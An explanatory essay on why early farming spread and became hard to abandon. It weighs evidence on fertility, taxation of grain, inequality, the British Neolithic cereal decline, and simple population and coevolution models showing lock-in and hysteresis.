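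An invented example shows how both can be true. A woman in a mobile camp has six children and loses two, while a woman in a settled camp has eight and loses three. The settled woman has lost more children, and a larger share of them, but she has raised five and the mobile woman four. If their daughters have and lose children at the same rates as their mothers, settled families will make up a larger share of the population in every generation. Page and colleagues propose that farming spread in the Neolithic through the same trade-off between child survival and fertility.

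Among the Agta, settling was therefore associated with higher child mortality. For the paradox to explain away the farmers' short stature, child mortality would have had to fall. The Agta evidence does not prove that Neolithic children fared the same way, but it makes the straightforward interpretation of the skeletons more plausible.

The Agta who farm more also have less free time. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues) is based on 10,706 observations from ten camps, where researchers recorded what everyone was doing four times a day. Adults spent about 35% of daylight resting, playing or socialising. In some camps, all the work outside camp was foraging, while in others up to 80% of it was something else, mainly farm labour.

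Dyble and colleagues fitted a line through the ten camps. On that line, leisure is about 15 percentage points lower in a camp at the 80% end than in one that only forages, a difference of nearly two hours in a 12-hour day. The estimate is rough because there are so few camps, and the data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from 2 to 28 points. The drop was 22 points for women, or more than two and a half hours, and about 7 points for men, though the drop for men might be due to chance.

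Dyble and colleagues do not know why the extra work fell on women. They suggest that women can join in farm work more easily than in hunting or fishing, which take years to learn, or that men were already getting close to the least rest they could manage with. Either way, an average for all Agta adults would hide most of the extra work women did.

These studies are an imperfect guide to the Neolithic. The first farmers had no markets and no landowners to work for. Wet rice probably yields far more than early wheat did, and the Agta can exchange a kilogram of fish for about a kilogram of rice, which raises the return from foraging too. According to *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children*, the Palanan Agta still spend about 75% of their subsistence time foraging, so they are at most partway to becoming farmers. Settled Agta also live closer to towns, where they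 meet more outsiders and face discrimination, and either could harm their health. The studies show that a way of life can spread while its followers get sicker and work longer, but they can't be used to estimate how large those effects were 10,000 years ago.

### More births among early farmers

*Human-Plant Coevolution*, a modelling study, notes that populations usually grew as never before once people took up farming. Researchers call this growth the Neolithic demographic transition. Archaeologists check whether births rose by measuring the share of young people among the dead in cemeteries, since a growing population leaves many young skeletons.

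The method has a weakness, since a wave of child deaths would also fill a cemetery with young skeletons. The houses at Çatalhöyük provide a separate check. Their number and density increased in the middle period, around the time the skeletons suggest a higher birth rate.

Farming could have raised fertility by changing how much energy women had to spare. *Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* reviews evidence that heavy physical work delays pregnancy and that women who gain weight while breastfeeding become fertile again sooner. Starchy food and less carrying of infants from camp to camp might have shortened the gap between births. But among the Agta, women in the more agricultural camps worked more, which complicates this explanation. If energy is the reason for their higher fertility, the extra food or the end of constant moving must have outweighed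 the extra labour.

*Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* finds a similar link in a wider range of societies. A woman whose share of farm work was one standard deviation above the average had about 0.33 more children, a modest difference. The link was weak among several peoples who already lived by farming.

The extra births may have made people shorter. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found smaller bodies among early farmers in the central Mediterranean while the population was growing. The study suggests that energy went into having children and fighting infections rather than growth. If so, short skeletons partly reflect the same process that made farmers numerous, which may be why poor health did not stop farming from spreading.

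Farming could spread without anyone preferring this outcome, as long as farmers left more descendants who also farmed. A family that stored grain for the winter and had another baby a year sooner could see the extra food and the new child, but could not compare its children's chances with those of foragers in an earlier century.

### The population ratchet

Wan's hypothetical band of foragers took up farming and grew too large to live on wild food, but the example doesn't include how long it takes a population to become trapped this way. A population that grows by a fraction *g* a year doubles in about 0.693/*g* years. At 0.1% a year, it doubles in about 690 years and quadruples in about 1,390.

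Take 200 foragers on land whose wild food can support exactly 200. They begin to farm, and their numbers grow by 0.1% a year.

| Years since farming began | People | Share that foraging could feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% |
| 25 | 205 | 98% |
| 250 | 257 | 78% |
| 690 | 400 | 50% |
| 1,390 | 800 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 1,480 | 14% |

The village gains five people in the first generation. If it stopped farming then, everyone could get by on slightly less food. If it stopped after 1,390 years, three quarters of the residents would have to leave or starve. No generation adds more than 2.5% to the population, so there is no single moment when the village loses the option to stop farming.

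According to Guzman and Weisdorf (2015), once fertility had returned to its original level, farmers were more numerous than their hunter-gatherer ancestors, ate worse and worked longer hours. The extra food had gone to feeding more people, even before any ruler took a share. The simulation in *Human-Plant Coevolution* likewise includes a growing human population that puts pressure on both old and new sources of food.

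The calculation assumes that the foragers start at the limit of their wild food. If they started at half that limit, the trap would close 690 years later. It also assumes that the land would still yield as much wild food as before. Clearing woods for fields would reduce that yield and close the trap sooner, while better fishing gear or new wild foods would close it later.

Steady growth is the least realistic assumption, because real populations suffer epidemics and famines. A village that lost three quarters of its people could in principle forage again. The growth rate also matters a great deal. At 0.05% a year the population takes 1,390 years to double, and at 0.5% it takes about 140. The crop growers of eastern North America can't have followed the table, because they grew domesticated plants for some two millennia while relying more on wild nuts. Either their numbers grew more slowly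 or they started with far more wild food than they needed.

The calculation also assumes that no one moves away. Farmers did move into new land, which relieved the pressure at home and spread farming to places where the pressure could build up again. The calculation also assumes that people either farm or forage, although they can hunt and gather for part of their food. Even in year 1,390, about 200 of the 800 could go back to foraging if the others let them use the land.

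The example produces hysteresis as well as lock-in if we add a temporary drought. Suppose the 200 foragers took up farming only because a drought had reduced their wild food to enough for 150. When the rains return centuries later, the land can again feed 200 foragers, but 800 people now live on it. Restoring the old climate therefore isn't enough for everyone to go back to foraging, which would require wild food to be four times as plentiful as it was before the drought. No one has measured thresholds like these for a real Neolithic population, so the hysteresis here is a result of the model rather than an observation.

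Early farmers did not necessarily return to foraging when their population fell. Çatalhöyük shrank in its last centuries as births fell and residents moved away, but those who stayed kept growing cereals and herding sheep. When they abandoned the site, they founded another settlement nearby.

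## Grain, taxes and the loss of autonomy

Early farmers could depend on grain without depending on a ruler. Households at Çatalhöyük kept their grain in their own houses, according to *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021). About 3,000 years after the residents left, the rulers of states in Egypt and Mesopotamia lived on what farmers grew. Although wheat and barley still had no aims, farmers had lost much of their control over their food and labour to other people.

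### Crops that a tax collector can find

The political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states developed around cereals because cereals are easy to tax. A wheat field is visible and ripens at one time, so a collector knows when to come and roughly how much to expect. The grain keeps for months, and the collector can measure it, divide it and haul it to a town to feed soldiers and builders. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Scott grants that legumes and tubers share some of these qualities, but he thinks only cereals can support a tax system and notes that history records no states built on cassava.

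Farmers can dig up cassava root at any time of year, and it rots soon afterwards. A tax collector would have to find it, dig it up and eat it quickly. Mayshar and colleagues describe people who deliberately used this kind of advantage. During the Dutch wars of 1557 to 1609, villagers on the Spanish army's route learned to leave their potatoes in the ground, because foraging soldiers preferred to take food from barns. In Malawi, many single women grow bitter, toxic cassava, which takes more work to prepare, because thieves prefer the sweet kind.

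Scott saw the early state as a protection racket. As the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Is Government a Protection Racket?* summarises his case, rulers needed walled towns and written records to control the stored grain and the people who had to hand it over. They also relied on forced labour, from temporary work gangs to debt bondage and slavery. Farmers often ran away, and sometimes revolted, when rulers took too much.

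States may also have caused the spread of grain. Reason's *Statist Just-So Stories*, a review of the same book, describes states that conquered their neighbours and forced them to grow it. In that case, a map of grain-growing states would partly show what rulers wanted people to plant.

### A ruler can create the surplus

An older explanation, which goes back to Adam Smith, is that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus fed rulers, soldiers and craftsmen. Mayshar and colleagues object that the population would have grown to consume the extra food, as in the population ratchet. They argue that a ruler needs only a crop worth seizing, and that seizing it produces the surplus.

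In a made-up village, the harvest grows with the square root of the number of farmers, because each extra farmer has to work poorer land. With 100 farmers, the village harvests 100 rations, exactly one for each. Then a chief starts taking a fifth of every harvest. The remaining 80 rations cannot feed all the farmers, so their number falls to 64 through hunger, flight or fewer births. Those 64 harvest 80 rations, the chief takes 16, and each farmer again has one. The land now supports 16 people who grow no food, although the village had no surplus before the tax.

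The formal model in *The Origin of the State* presents rulers more favorably. Farmers in the model choose between tubers, which nobody can seize, and cereals, which attract both bandits and tax collectors. A ruler who wants steady revenue keeps the bandits away and commits to a fixed tax rate. Farmers lose autonomy but gain security, and they end up better off than they would be without a state. This result depends on the ruler keeping that commitment, which early farmers had few ways to enforce.

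The model also differs from the older explanation in predicting that states will appear where cereals yield much more than tubers, since only there will farmers grow cereals despite the taxes. Rich land should make no difference by itself.

### Testing grain against good land

Mayshar and colleagues tested the prediction on several datasets. The first was the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of more than 1,200 societies, most of them described in the 19th century or the first half of the 20th. It ranks political organisation on five levels, from no authority above the local community up to large states. Societies that relied mainly on cereals ranked about 0.7 levels higher than the others.

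Since rulers may have imposed the grain, Mayshar and colleagues needed a cause of crop choice that rulers could not affect, and they used climate. They estimated how many more calories a hectare of each society's land could yield under cereals than under roots or tubers, with simple methods and no irrigation. Where this advantage was one standard deviation larger, a society was about 20 percentage points more likely to depend mainly on cereals. They then measured how hierarchy varied with the part of crop choice that climate explains, a technique known as instrumental variables. By this estimate, growing cereals raised a society's hierarchy by about 1.2 levels, slightly more than the step from a tribe to a small chiefdom. Once they took crops into account, the productivity of the land had almost no effect on hierarchy.

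The technique works only if climate affects politics solely through the choice of crop. That is doubtful, because places that favour tubers are mostly tropical and differ in other ways that could affect politics, such as their diseases.

Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced these results in a replication also called *The Origin of the State*, then varied the method. When they capped the highest 3% of values for the cereals' advantage, the effect of cereals, controlling for land productivity, fell by half, to a size that chance could produce 19% of the time. Among societies that farmed, hierarchy rose with reliance on farming, whichever crop people grew. In one version that controlled for climate type throughout, productive land predicted hierarchy and cereals did not. The *Atlas* therefore supports the grain theory only weakly.

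The replication did not cover the other data, some of which are more persuasive. After 1492, ships carried maize, potatoes and cassava out of the Americas and brought in wheat, rice and other crops. This changed the advantage of cereals over tubers in nearly every country, for reasons unrelated to local politics. Mayshar and colleagues followed 151 countries from AD 1000 to 1950, using an index of hierarchy that runs from 0 to 1. A one-standard-deviation rise in the cereals' advantage was associated with a rise of 0.19 in the index, while a change in land productivity had no clear effect. Before 1500, the countries that would gain most from the new crops had been developing no differently from the rest. Colonisation happened at the same time, and leaving out colonies shrank the estimate by about a third.

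In a comparison more directly relevant to the first states, Mayshar and colleagues divided the map into squares one degree wide and looked for Old World cities founded before AD 400. They found at least one in 21% of the squares where wild relatives of cereals could grow but wild relatives of roots and tubers could not, and in 1.3% of all other squares. The result held when they compared squares within the same country. Even so, the Fertile Crescent and similar regions may have had other features that favoured cities.

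New Guinea provides a simpler test of the idea that surplus food creates rulers. The sweet potato reached the island in the 17th century and soon became the staple of the highlands. Harvests, population and feasts all grew. But the highlanders remained divided into small warring groups and no state emerged, which is hard to explain if the idea is correct.

A case from the Congo is harder to interpret. In the 17th century a leader of the Bushong people promoted maize, and the Bushong became a kingdom, while the Lele across the river avoided cereals and remained without one. Mayshar and colleagues count this as evidence that the crop led to the kingdom. But the leader came before the maize, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the same story to argue that political change comes first. In this case, at least, someone with power helped decide that people would depend on grain.

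The evidence counts more strongly against the surplus theory than for grain as the cause of states. ggd.world's *The Origins of States* discusses research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who reject both crop type and imposition by elites as the explanation. They find that states arose most often on rich land that people had little reason to leave.

### Two thousand years of similar houses

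Farming also changed who had a claim to food. A family that sows a field needs assurance that the neighbours will not eat the crop. In a 2019 paper, the economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi argued that farming and private property each depended on the other, which made it hard for either to start. If so, property was part of farming from early on, and one might expect rich and poor families to appear soon afterwards.

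Archaeologists look for them by comparing the sizes of houses. They summarise the differences in a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the houses in a settlement are the same size and approaches 1 if one house has nearly all the space. A hamlet with houses of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 square metres has a Gini of 0.24.

*100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) compares inequality in settlements across nine regions during the 2,000 years before and after crops became common. In most regions the typical Gini coefficient was between 0.2 and 0.3 in both periods, and no region showed a clear rise. Ploughing with animals, which many researchers blame for inequality, did not clearly raise it either. Kerig and colleagues suggest that where land was plentiful, the size of a farm depended on its team of oxen, so most farms were about the same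 size.

A larger study, *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025), did find a rise in inequality, using measurements of more than 47,000 homes at over 1,100 sites. Lasting inequality typically began more than a thousand years after people started to cultivate plants. Washington State University's *New study reveals wealth inequality's deep roots in human prehistory* (2025) puts the delay at about 1,500 years. The two studies are compatible, because Kerig and colleagues' regional estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest increase.

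Kohler and colleagues link the increase in inequality to a shortage of land. While land is plentiful, a harvest depends mainly on how many people are available to work, and a family that dislikes its neighbours' terms can clear a field elsewhere. When good land runs out, families without it have to bargain with those that have it. Inequality also grew as small settlements came under larger ones.

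Farming did not lead to the same degree of inequality everywhere. In 2017 a team led by Kohler compared house sizes in Eurasia and the Americas. According to *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin*, which recounts this research, inequality levelled off about 2,500 years after farming began, then climbed again in Eurasia but not in the Americas. Researchers attributed the climb to ploughing and to warrior elites who could hold more territory. However, Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues found in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* (2025) that output and settlement size explain little of the variation. In *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* (2025), Feinman, Cervantes Quequezana and colleagues point to differences in how people governed themselves. If they are right, farming communities had some choice about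 how unequal they became.

House sizes are a poor guide to power, though. In some New Guinea societies, an ambitious leader known as a big-man collects pigs and shells and gains influence by giving them away. He controls far more wealth than his neighbours, but Kerig and colleagues note that his house is not much larger than theirs. Early farming villages could have had such leaders without any sign of it in their floor plans. The method also compares houses only within a settlement, so it would not detect that a village of equals paid tribute to a town.

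### Farmers as members of a colony

The economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall argue that farming subordinated individuals to the production of the group, a loss of autonomy that does not require a ruler. Large groups could divide the work of growing food more finely and produce more, which helped them displace smaller groups. Members of the large groups specialised and became less able to live apart from the group.

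Gowdy and Krall base this on a comparison with insects. Krall (2023) observes in *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* that many species of ants and termites grow fungus, much as people grow annual grains. Both these insects and people lived in cooperative groups before they farmed, and farming extended the division of labour in both. She calls a group a "superorganism" when it is so integrated that it resembles a single body.

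The comparison with ant colonies explains how people in a village with no chief could lose freedom through chores that nobody could skip, but it works less well for a kingdom. Worker ants mostly raise their own sisters and do not breed, so they have little to gain by leaving the colony. Peasants had children and interests of their own, and the runaways in Scott's account acted on those interests. Saying that "the group" benefited also hides that some people collected taxes from others.

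### Who controlled the store

Some foragers were unequal too. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Alain Testart found that hunter-gatherers who stored seasonal food tended to have more social inequality. Some foragers in California settled in permanent villages with more complex social ranks at about the same time as they began to dry and store salmon. Dow and Reed (2023), in *The economics of early inequality*, trace the barriers that kept some people off good land to settled foragers who lived before farming. These cases are evidence against farming itself as the cause of inequality, but they fit the idea that stored food gives power to those who control it.

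Stored food alone did not produce a state. People in the Jordan Valley built a large communal storage pit around 9000 BC, some 6,000 years before the first states. Mayshar and colleagues infer that someone had to oversee the pit and share out the food. But that person would have had little power over neighbours who could live on wild plants and game. Cereals in the region could still seed themselves, and nobody fully depended on them.

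Power over farmers may have required that they could not live without grain, that someone could withhold it, and that they had nowhere better to go. This would explain the long delay between farming and states, since population growth only gradually made people dependent on grain and closed off their alternatives. By then a farmer could still refuse the tax, but doing so would have been ruinous, as shutting down the power grid would be for a country today. The power came from controlling the grain, and anyone who controls a necessity could gain similar power, including someone who controls an input that AI systems need.

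Ancient Egypt can be used to test the last condition because desert surrounds the fertile banks of the Nile. *Pharaoh's Cage* (Mayoral and Olsson, 2026) uses climate records to estimate how productive the valley and the land around it were between 2685 and 750 BC. When more rain fell outside the valley, pyramid building and military activity increased at first, but political instability followed. Mayoral and Olsson attribute this instability to farmers being able to make a living elsewhere and no longer having to accept high taxes. The evidence is indirect, since the study tracks how long rulers and dynasties lasted and not how many farmers left, but it suggests that people who depended on grain regained some control when they had an alternative. Some people went further and gave up grain altogether.

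People could also gain control without leaving grain-based societies. In the Breakthrough Institute's *With the Grain*, the food historian Rachel Laudan accepts that such societies at first increased work and inequality and harmed health. She argues that over time they reduced labour and inequality and gave more people good food and a say in politics, which foraging and herding societies did not do. These changes took thousands of years, too long to help an Egyptian farmer. Most people today need cereals as much as that farmer did, but few owe a share of the harvest to whoever guards the granary.

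## People who gave up farming or never took it up

Farmers brought cereals to Britain around 4000 BC. *Did Neolithic farming fail?* (Stevens and Fuller, 2012) argues that people there largely stopped growing them about 700 years later, and lived mostly by herding and on wild foods such as hazelnuts until about 1500 BC. The population ratchet makes a return to wild food harder with every century of farming, so Britain would be an important exception. People built Stonehenge during this period, so they could evidently still organise large projects with little cereal farming.

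### Counting dated grains and nutshells

Archaeologists cannot simply count the charred grain in Neolithic pits, because some of it is much younger than the pits. People have grown cereals all over the British Isles for the last 3,500 years, and stray grains sink into older soil. At Durrington Walls, a late Neolithic site near Stonehenge, excavators sampled carefully, but none of the dated cereals were Neolithic. To deal with this problem, Stevens and Fuller (2015), in *Alternative strategies to agriculture*, collected more than 700 radiocarbon dates, each measured on the remains of a crop or an edible wild plant rather than on something found nearby. Of the crop dates, 19% fell around 500 BC or later.

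They then added the dates together. A radiocarbon date is a range of possible years, some more likely than others. Suppose one grain dates to between 3500 and 3300 BC and another to between 3400 and 3200 BC, with every year in each range equally likely. Each grain adds 1/200 to every year in its range, so the total is 1/100 for each year in the century they share and 1/200 for each year in the centuries on either side. With hundreds of dates, the totals form a curve. Stevens and Fuller treat a high point on the curve as a sign of a larger population, because more people would have left more food waste for archaeologists to find and date.

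On the British mainland, the curve rises after 4000 BC and drops steeply after about 3350 BC. The number of dates on wild plants fell to about 30% of its earlier level, and the number on cereals fell to about 13%. Cereal dates then dwindled to a trace over the next three centuries and stayed rare until about 2300 BC. Hazelnuts therefore became more important relative to grain, although people left fewer remains of both. Stevens and Fuller infer that the population shrank to about a quarter of its former size.

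They think the climate played a key role. Temperatures dropped and the weather then became wetter, which can ruin harvests and rot stored grain. Sediment from Templevanny Lough, a lake in western Ireland, records an especially cool and wet spell from 3360 to 3290 BC, when people left the area and woodland grew back completely. On the Scottish islands, however, people grew more barley, which tolerates cold better than wheat, and kept growing it until about 2850 BC. The climate explanation is hard to test because climate records can disagree even at a single site. It also doesn't explain the length of the gap, since cereals remained scarce on the mainland for centuries after warmer weather returned around 3200 BC.

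### The challenge from Scotland

Bishop (2015), in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, used the Scottish plant remains to argue that the importance of cereals varied between localities, so no single account fits all of the British Isles. Several mainland sites from the period of the supposed collapse had plenty of grain. A pit at Lairg, in the far north, held 3,546 grains of barley and wheat, and one at Stoneyhill Farm in Aberdeenshire held more than 825 grains, mostly barley.

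Stevens and Fuller replied that only 4 of the 13 mainland sites they checked clearly had more than ten grains. The securely dated ones fell between 3400 and 2900 BC, which extended the decline but still left centuries with almost no confirmed cereals. They also suspected that the Lairg grain was older than the charcoal used to date it. In *Summed radiocarbon probability distributions from cereal grains*, Bishop (2015) answered that Stevens and Fuller had confused the pit with a different cairn on the site.

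Bishop also objects more generally to the curve itself. If archaeologists date ten grains from one pit, the curve rises ten times as much as for one grain, though nobody grew more food. Other researchers correct for this by giving each phase of a site equal weight, but Stevens and Fuller did not. Bishop attributes the early Neolithic peak to heavier sampling, and if the peak is too high, the fall after it looks too steep. The Scottish radiocarbon database has 211 dates on cereals from only 57 sites, so a few well-studied places could have a large effect on the curve.

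Comparing nuts with grain can also mislead. Archaeologists often choose nutshell for dating because many cereal grains are too small or badly preserved. Many sites have both foods but a date for only one. Stevens and Fuller's list for southeast England has 30 sites, 17 with dates on crops and 18 with dates on wild plants, so only 5 have both. At the other 25, a village that ate both could look like one that ate only nuts or only grain because of what archaeologists chose to date.

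Stevens and Fuller argue that a simple bias towards one period would not produce a rise, a fall and another rise. They add that the continuing hazelnut dates show that people still left datable food waste. The first argument is weak because different biases could affect different periods. For example, Bronze Age farmers may have ploughed away many late Neolithic settlements.

Later research has strengthened Bishop's case in northern Scotland. *Recession or Resilience* (2023) reconstructs the environment at Lairg using 20 radiocarbon-dated samples and finds that people there grew cereals throughout the supposed recession. They already relied on barley and used well-drained ground. ScARF's *Agriculture and Domestic Husbandry*, a guide to research in the Highlands, accepts this evidence and considers Bishop's challenge persuasive.

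Cereals can also leave no charred grain, so grain counts can miss them. *Neolithic culinary traditions revealed by cereal, milk and meat lipids in pottery* reports traces of wheat in cooking pots from Scottish crannogs (artificial islands in lakes), in a region where charred wheat is almost absent. But the pots date from about 3600 to 3300 BC, mostly before the steep decline, so they don't show that people still ate cereals afterwards.

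The claim that people abandoned cereals throughout Britain is therefore wrong for at least part of northern Scotland. A large decline farther south remains plausible. Bishop agrees that the evidence for late Neolithic cereals in southern Scotland is insubstantial, and careless digging is unlikely to explain why excavators found none at Durrington Walls. Researchers at the University of York have proposed a doctoral project to establish whether the reduction was widespread or local.

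Even if Stevens and Fuller are right about England, people there did not give up farming altogether. They kept herds, so they replaced their dependence on cereals with greater dependence on domesticated animals. Many people may also have died early, unless the population fell by three quarters because people moved away or had far fewer children. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin linked to evidence of the Neolithic decline* describes a similar population collapse across the Channel, with woodland spreading between 2900 and 2500 BC. This suggests that fields and pastures went out of use because the people who worked them were gone.

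### The Mlabri

The Mlabri come from forests in northeastern Thailand and western Laos. About 400 of them live in Thailand. According to *An Evolutionary Road Less Traveled* (2005), they mostly hunted and gathered, moving from place to place, until farming and modern development spread into their land. Thai people have called them "spirits of the yellow leaves" because they moved camp when the leaves on their shelters turned yellow.

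In *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group*, Oota, Pakendorf and colleagues (2005) found that the Mlabri, a hunter-gatherer group, had no variation in their mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Mutations build up differences in a large, old population, so they concluded that very few people founded the group, some 500 to 800 years ago. Together with evidence from the Mlabri language and oral traditions, this led them to suggest that the founders came from a farming people and took up foraging.

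The DNA is good evidence that the group began small, but it is not evidence of what the founders ate. A few foragers who split off from a larger band could have left descendants with equally uniform DNA. The case for farming ancestors therefore depends on the language, the traditions and links to neighbouring farmers, and other researchers dispute it.

If the founders did leave a farming village, their small number and the surrounding forest would have made leaving much easier, because a few families can live on wild food that would never feed everyone they left behind. This is a reasonable inference, but there is no direct evidence of why they left or where they learned to forage. The villagers who stayed would still have depended on their crops.

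### California

Many peoples of California lived in permanent villages, worked hard and accumulated wealth, all without farming. In a passage of *The Dawn of Everything* reproduced in Energy Skeptic's *Why were California & Pacific NW Native tribes so different from each other?*, Graeber and Wengrow argue that these peoples refused to farm, and call them "anti-agricultural" rather than pre-agricultural. Maize reached the neighbouring Southwest about 4,000 years ago, and they think Californians almost certainly noticed it. Nearly all peoples on the eastern seaboard of North America took up at least some food crops, while those on the West Coast took up none.

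The same passage describes California as unusually rich in wild food, which suggests a simpler explanation. People who can fill their stores with wild food have little reason to clear and weed a field. Those who knew about maize but didn't grow it may have refused on principle, but they may also have decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

Graeber and Wengrow put more weight on culture, particularly on how peoples define themselves against their neighbours. They had developed this idea in *Many seasons ago* (Wengrow and Graeber 2018), which is about foragers on the Pacific coast who rejected slavery. The paper is weaker evidence that people rejected crops for this reason, because the neighbours who kept slaves were also foragers. The best test would be a place where people declined maize even though it would clearly have fed them better than wild food did. Without such a case, abundant wild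 food is the better-supported cause, though culture may have contributed.

Refusing crops was also easier than giving them up would have been. Californians had never relied on maize to feed a larger population than wild food could support, so they could refuse it without anyone going hungry.

### What made it possible to leave

Low population density probably mattered in both Britain and Thailand. British farming was about 650 years old when the decline began. At the ratchet's growth rate of 0.1% a year, a village that started with as many people as wild food could support would have nearly doubled by then. If it then lost three quarters of its people, the survivors would be about half the number that wild food could support.

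*The return of the Beaker Folk?* gives some further reason to think that late Neolithic Britain had few people. Many migrants arrived from the continent at the end of the period, and archaeologists have found little sign of fighting, perhaps because there was plenty of land. But the paper also cites the disputed grain dates, so it is only partly independent evidence. It is also unclear whether the fall in population or the move away from crops came first. People may have died because their crops failed, and the survivors may have managed on wild food only because so many had died.

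A fall in population was not enough to make people give up farming. When Çatalhöyük shrank, its remaining residents kept growing cereals. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* finds that the population of most regions boomed and then declined within a few hundred years of the first farmers' arrival, and that more booms and declines followed. Britain's population declined again in the late Bronze Age, but that time cereals remained widespread.

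Stevens and Fuller report that early British farmers ate more wild plants than people did in any later period. These farmers had few grinding stones, and on the mainland archaeologists have found no grain pits or other suitable stores from just before 3350 BC. Their teeth show little decay. They may have eaten grain only in some seasons, mixed with wild plants. If so, they still had the skills to live without it, and they had little equipment to abandon. By the middle Bronze Age, evidence for wild foods is much scarcer. This difference is the most convincing explanation for why the first decline led people away from cereals and the later one did not, although archaeologists are inferring skills from food waste and missing tools.

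The Scottish islands fit the same explanation. The hazelnuts dated to this period come only from the mainland, so the islanders may have had fewer alternatives when the weather worsened. They responded by growing and storing more barley. But this comparison covers only two regions, and differences in what archaeologists chose to date could have affected the result.

The absence of a state probably made it easier to give up farming or never start, but it cannot have been decisive. Nobody in Neolithic Britain or California had to give grain to a tax collector or answer to a king for not sowing a field. But early farmers in the Fertile Crescent also lived without states for thousands of years, and most kept farming. A state matters more once people want to leave, as Scott's account of runaway peasants suggests, and so does having somewhere to go. The farmers along the Nile had neither advantage,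 because a ruler taxed them and there was desert on both sides.

Farming locked people in to very different degrees. A few families with a forest nearby could leave at almost any time. A whole region could perhaps give up cereals if it still had herds and hazelnuts, but in Britain this seems to have happened only alongside a severe loss of population. Going back became harder as populations outgrew the supply of wild food and as people stopped using the other foods they knew. It became harder still when neighbours or rulers closed off land they might have moved to.

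## Two simulations in which farming becomes hard to leave

Archaeologists cannot rerun the Neolithic under different conditions to see which farmers would have gone back to foraging. Modellers can attempt something similar by simulating people and plants with a few rules and changing one condition at a time. *Human-Plant Coevolution* models a human population and a plant population that change each other over time. *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small world whose inhabitants learn for themselves whether to farm. Neither model reproduces the history of a real region, so the models can be used to identify conditions that would make farming hard to leave, but not to establish that those conditions existed.

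### People and plants that support each other

In *Human-Plant Coevolution*, a population grows quickly while it is small and levels off near its carrying capacity, the number its surroundings can support. If there are *H* people now, the number at the next step is

*H* + *rH* − *rH*²/*K*

where *r* is their growth rate and *K* is their carrying capacity. When *H* equals *K*, the last two terms cancel and the population stops growing. Plants follow the same rule with their own values.

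Each population raises the other's carrying capacity, so growth in one allows the other to grow. The carrying capacity for people is *K* = *b* + *aP*, where *b* is the number of people other resources can support, *P* is the number of plants, and *a* is the number of additional people each plant can support. People raise the plants' carrying capacity in the same way, until the plants fill the available land.

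Each population also contains a range of types, from weakly to strongly mutualistic. Among people, a type is a set of habits, such as weeding or storing seed, and among plants it could be the size of some part. Types differ in how much they give the partner and in how well they live on other resources. At each step a few individuals change type at random, and then the more successful types increase their share. Strongly mutualistic types do better when the partner provides more than half of a population's carrying capacity, and weakly mutualistic types do better when it provides less.

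Much of the model's output comes from that last rule, which assumes that a population that relies heavily on its partner will come to rely on it even more. The model does not calculate how many offspring each type would leave. The assumption is reasonable for a cereal in a field that people harvest and resow, where plants that hold on to their grain leave more offspring. It is less obviously reasonable for people, who might respond to heavy reliance on one crop by looking for other food.

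### Larger populations that lose more

A simplified case shows how growth and dependence go together. If land is unlimited and people and plants have the same values of *b* and *a*, each population settles at the size *x* where *x* = *b* + *ax*, so *x* = *b*/(1 − *a*).

If weakly mutualistic types have *b* = 100 and *a* = 0.2, and each population starts at 100, its partner raises the number it can reach to 120, then to 124, and eventually to 125. Strongly mutualistic types, with *b* = 20 and *a* = 0.9, each settle at 200.

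| | Weakly mutualistic | Strongly mutualistic |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by other resources (*b*) | 100 | 20 |
| Added by each partner (*a*) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Size of each population together | 125 | 200 |
| Size if the partner vanishes | 100 | 20 |
| Loss if the partner vanishes | 20% | 90% |

The strongly mutualistic populations are 60% larger, but they would lose far more by separating. They would fall below the 100 that their ancestors could have kept, because they have become worse at living on anything else. *Human-Plant Coevolution* suggests how this could happen to people. They could lose foraging skills within a generation if they spent their time teaching children to farm. People who settled in one place would exhaust the wild food nearby, and the busiest weeks in the fields might coincide with the best weeks for hunting or gathering.

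The survivors could eventually recover. With the partner gone, weakly mutualistic types would do better and *b* would climb back towards 100. Recovery is easy in the model because random changes always leave a few individuals of every type. In reality, a field might contain no plants that still shattered, and a village might have nobody who remembered how to live on wild food.

The example also depends on *a* being less than 1. At 1 or above, the two populations would increase each other's numbers forever, as happens in the simplest models of mutualism reviewed in *Ecological theory of mutualism* (Hale and Valdovinos, 2021). In more realistic models, the benefits level off and the partners usually settle at stable, high numbers. But if one partner cannot live alone, as maize cannot, the partnership collapses when either population falls below a threshold, because it can no longer support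 the other.

### How hysteresis arises

Both states in the table can last under the same conditions. In the weak state, the partner supports 25 of the 125, which is less than half, so weakly mutualistic types keep their advantage. In the strong state, the partner supports 180 of the 200, so strongly mutualistic types keep theirs. Which state the populations are in therefore depends on their history as well as the conditions.

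Suppose the populations start in the weak state, and better weather multiplies what every individual gives its partner by *k*. The partner's share of the carrying capacity reaches one half when 0.2*k* = 0.5, or *k* = 2.5. Beyond that point, strongly mutualistic types take over, and the populations grow until they run out of land. When the weather returns to normal, each individual gives its partner 0.9, which is still well above one half, so the strong state persists.

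The change reverses only if the weather becomes much worse than it was at the start. Weakly mutualistic types regain the advantage only when 0.9*k* falls below 0.5, which means *k* below about 0.56. By then each population has shrunk from 200 to 40. The hysteresis is the difference between the threshold for the change, 2.5, and the threshold for its reversal, about 0.56.

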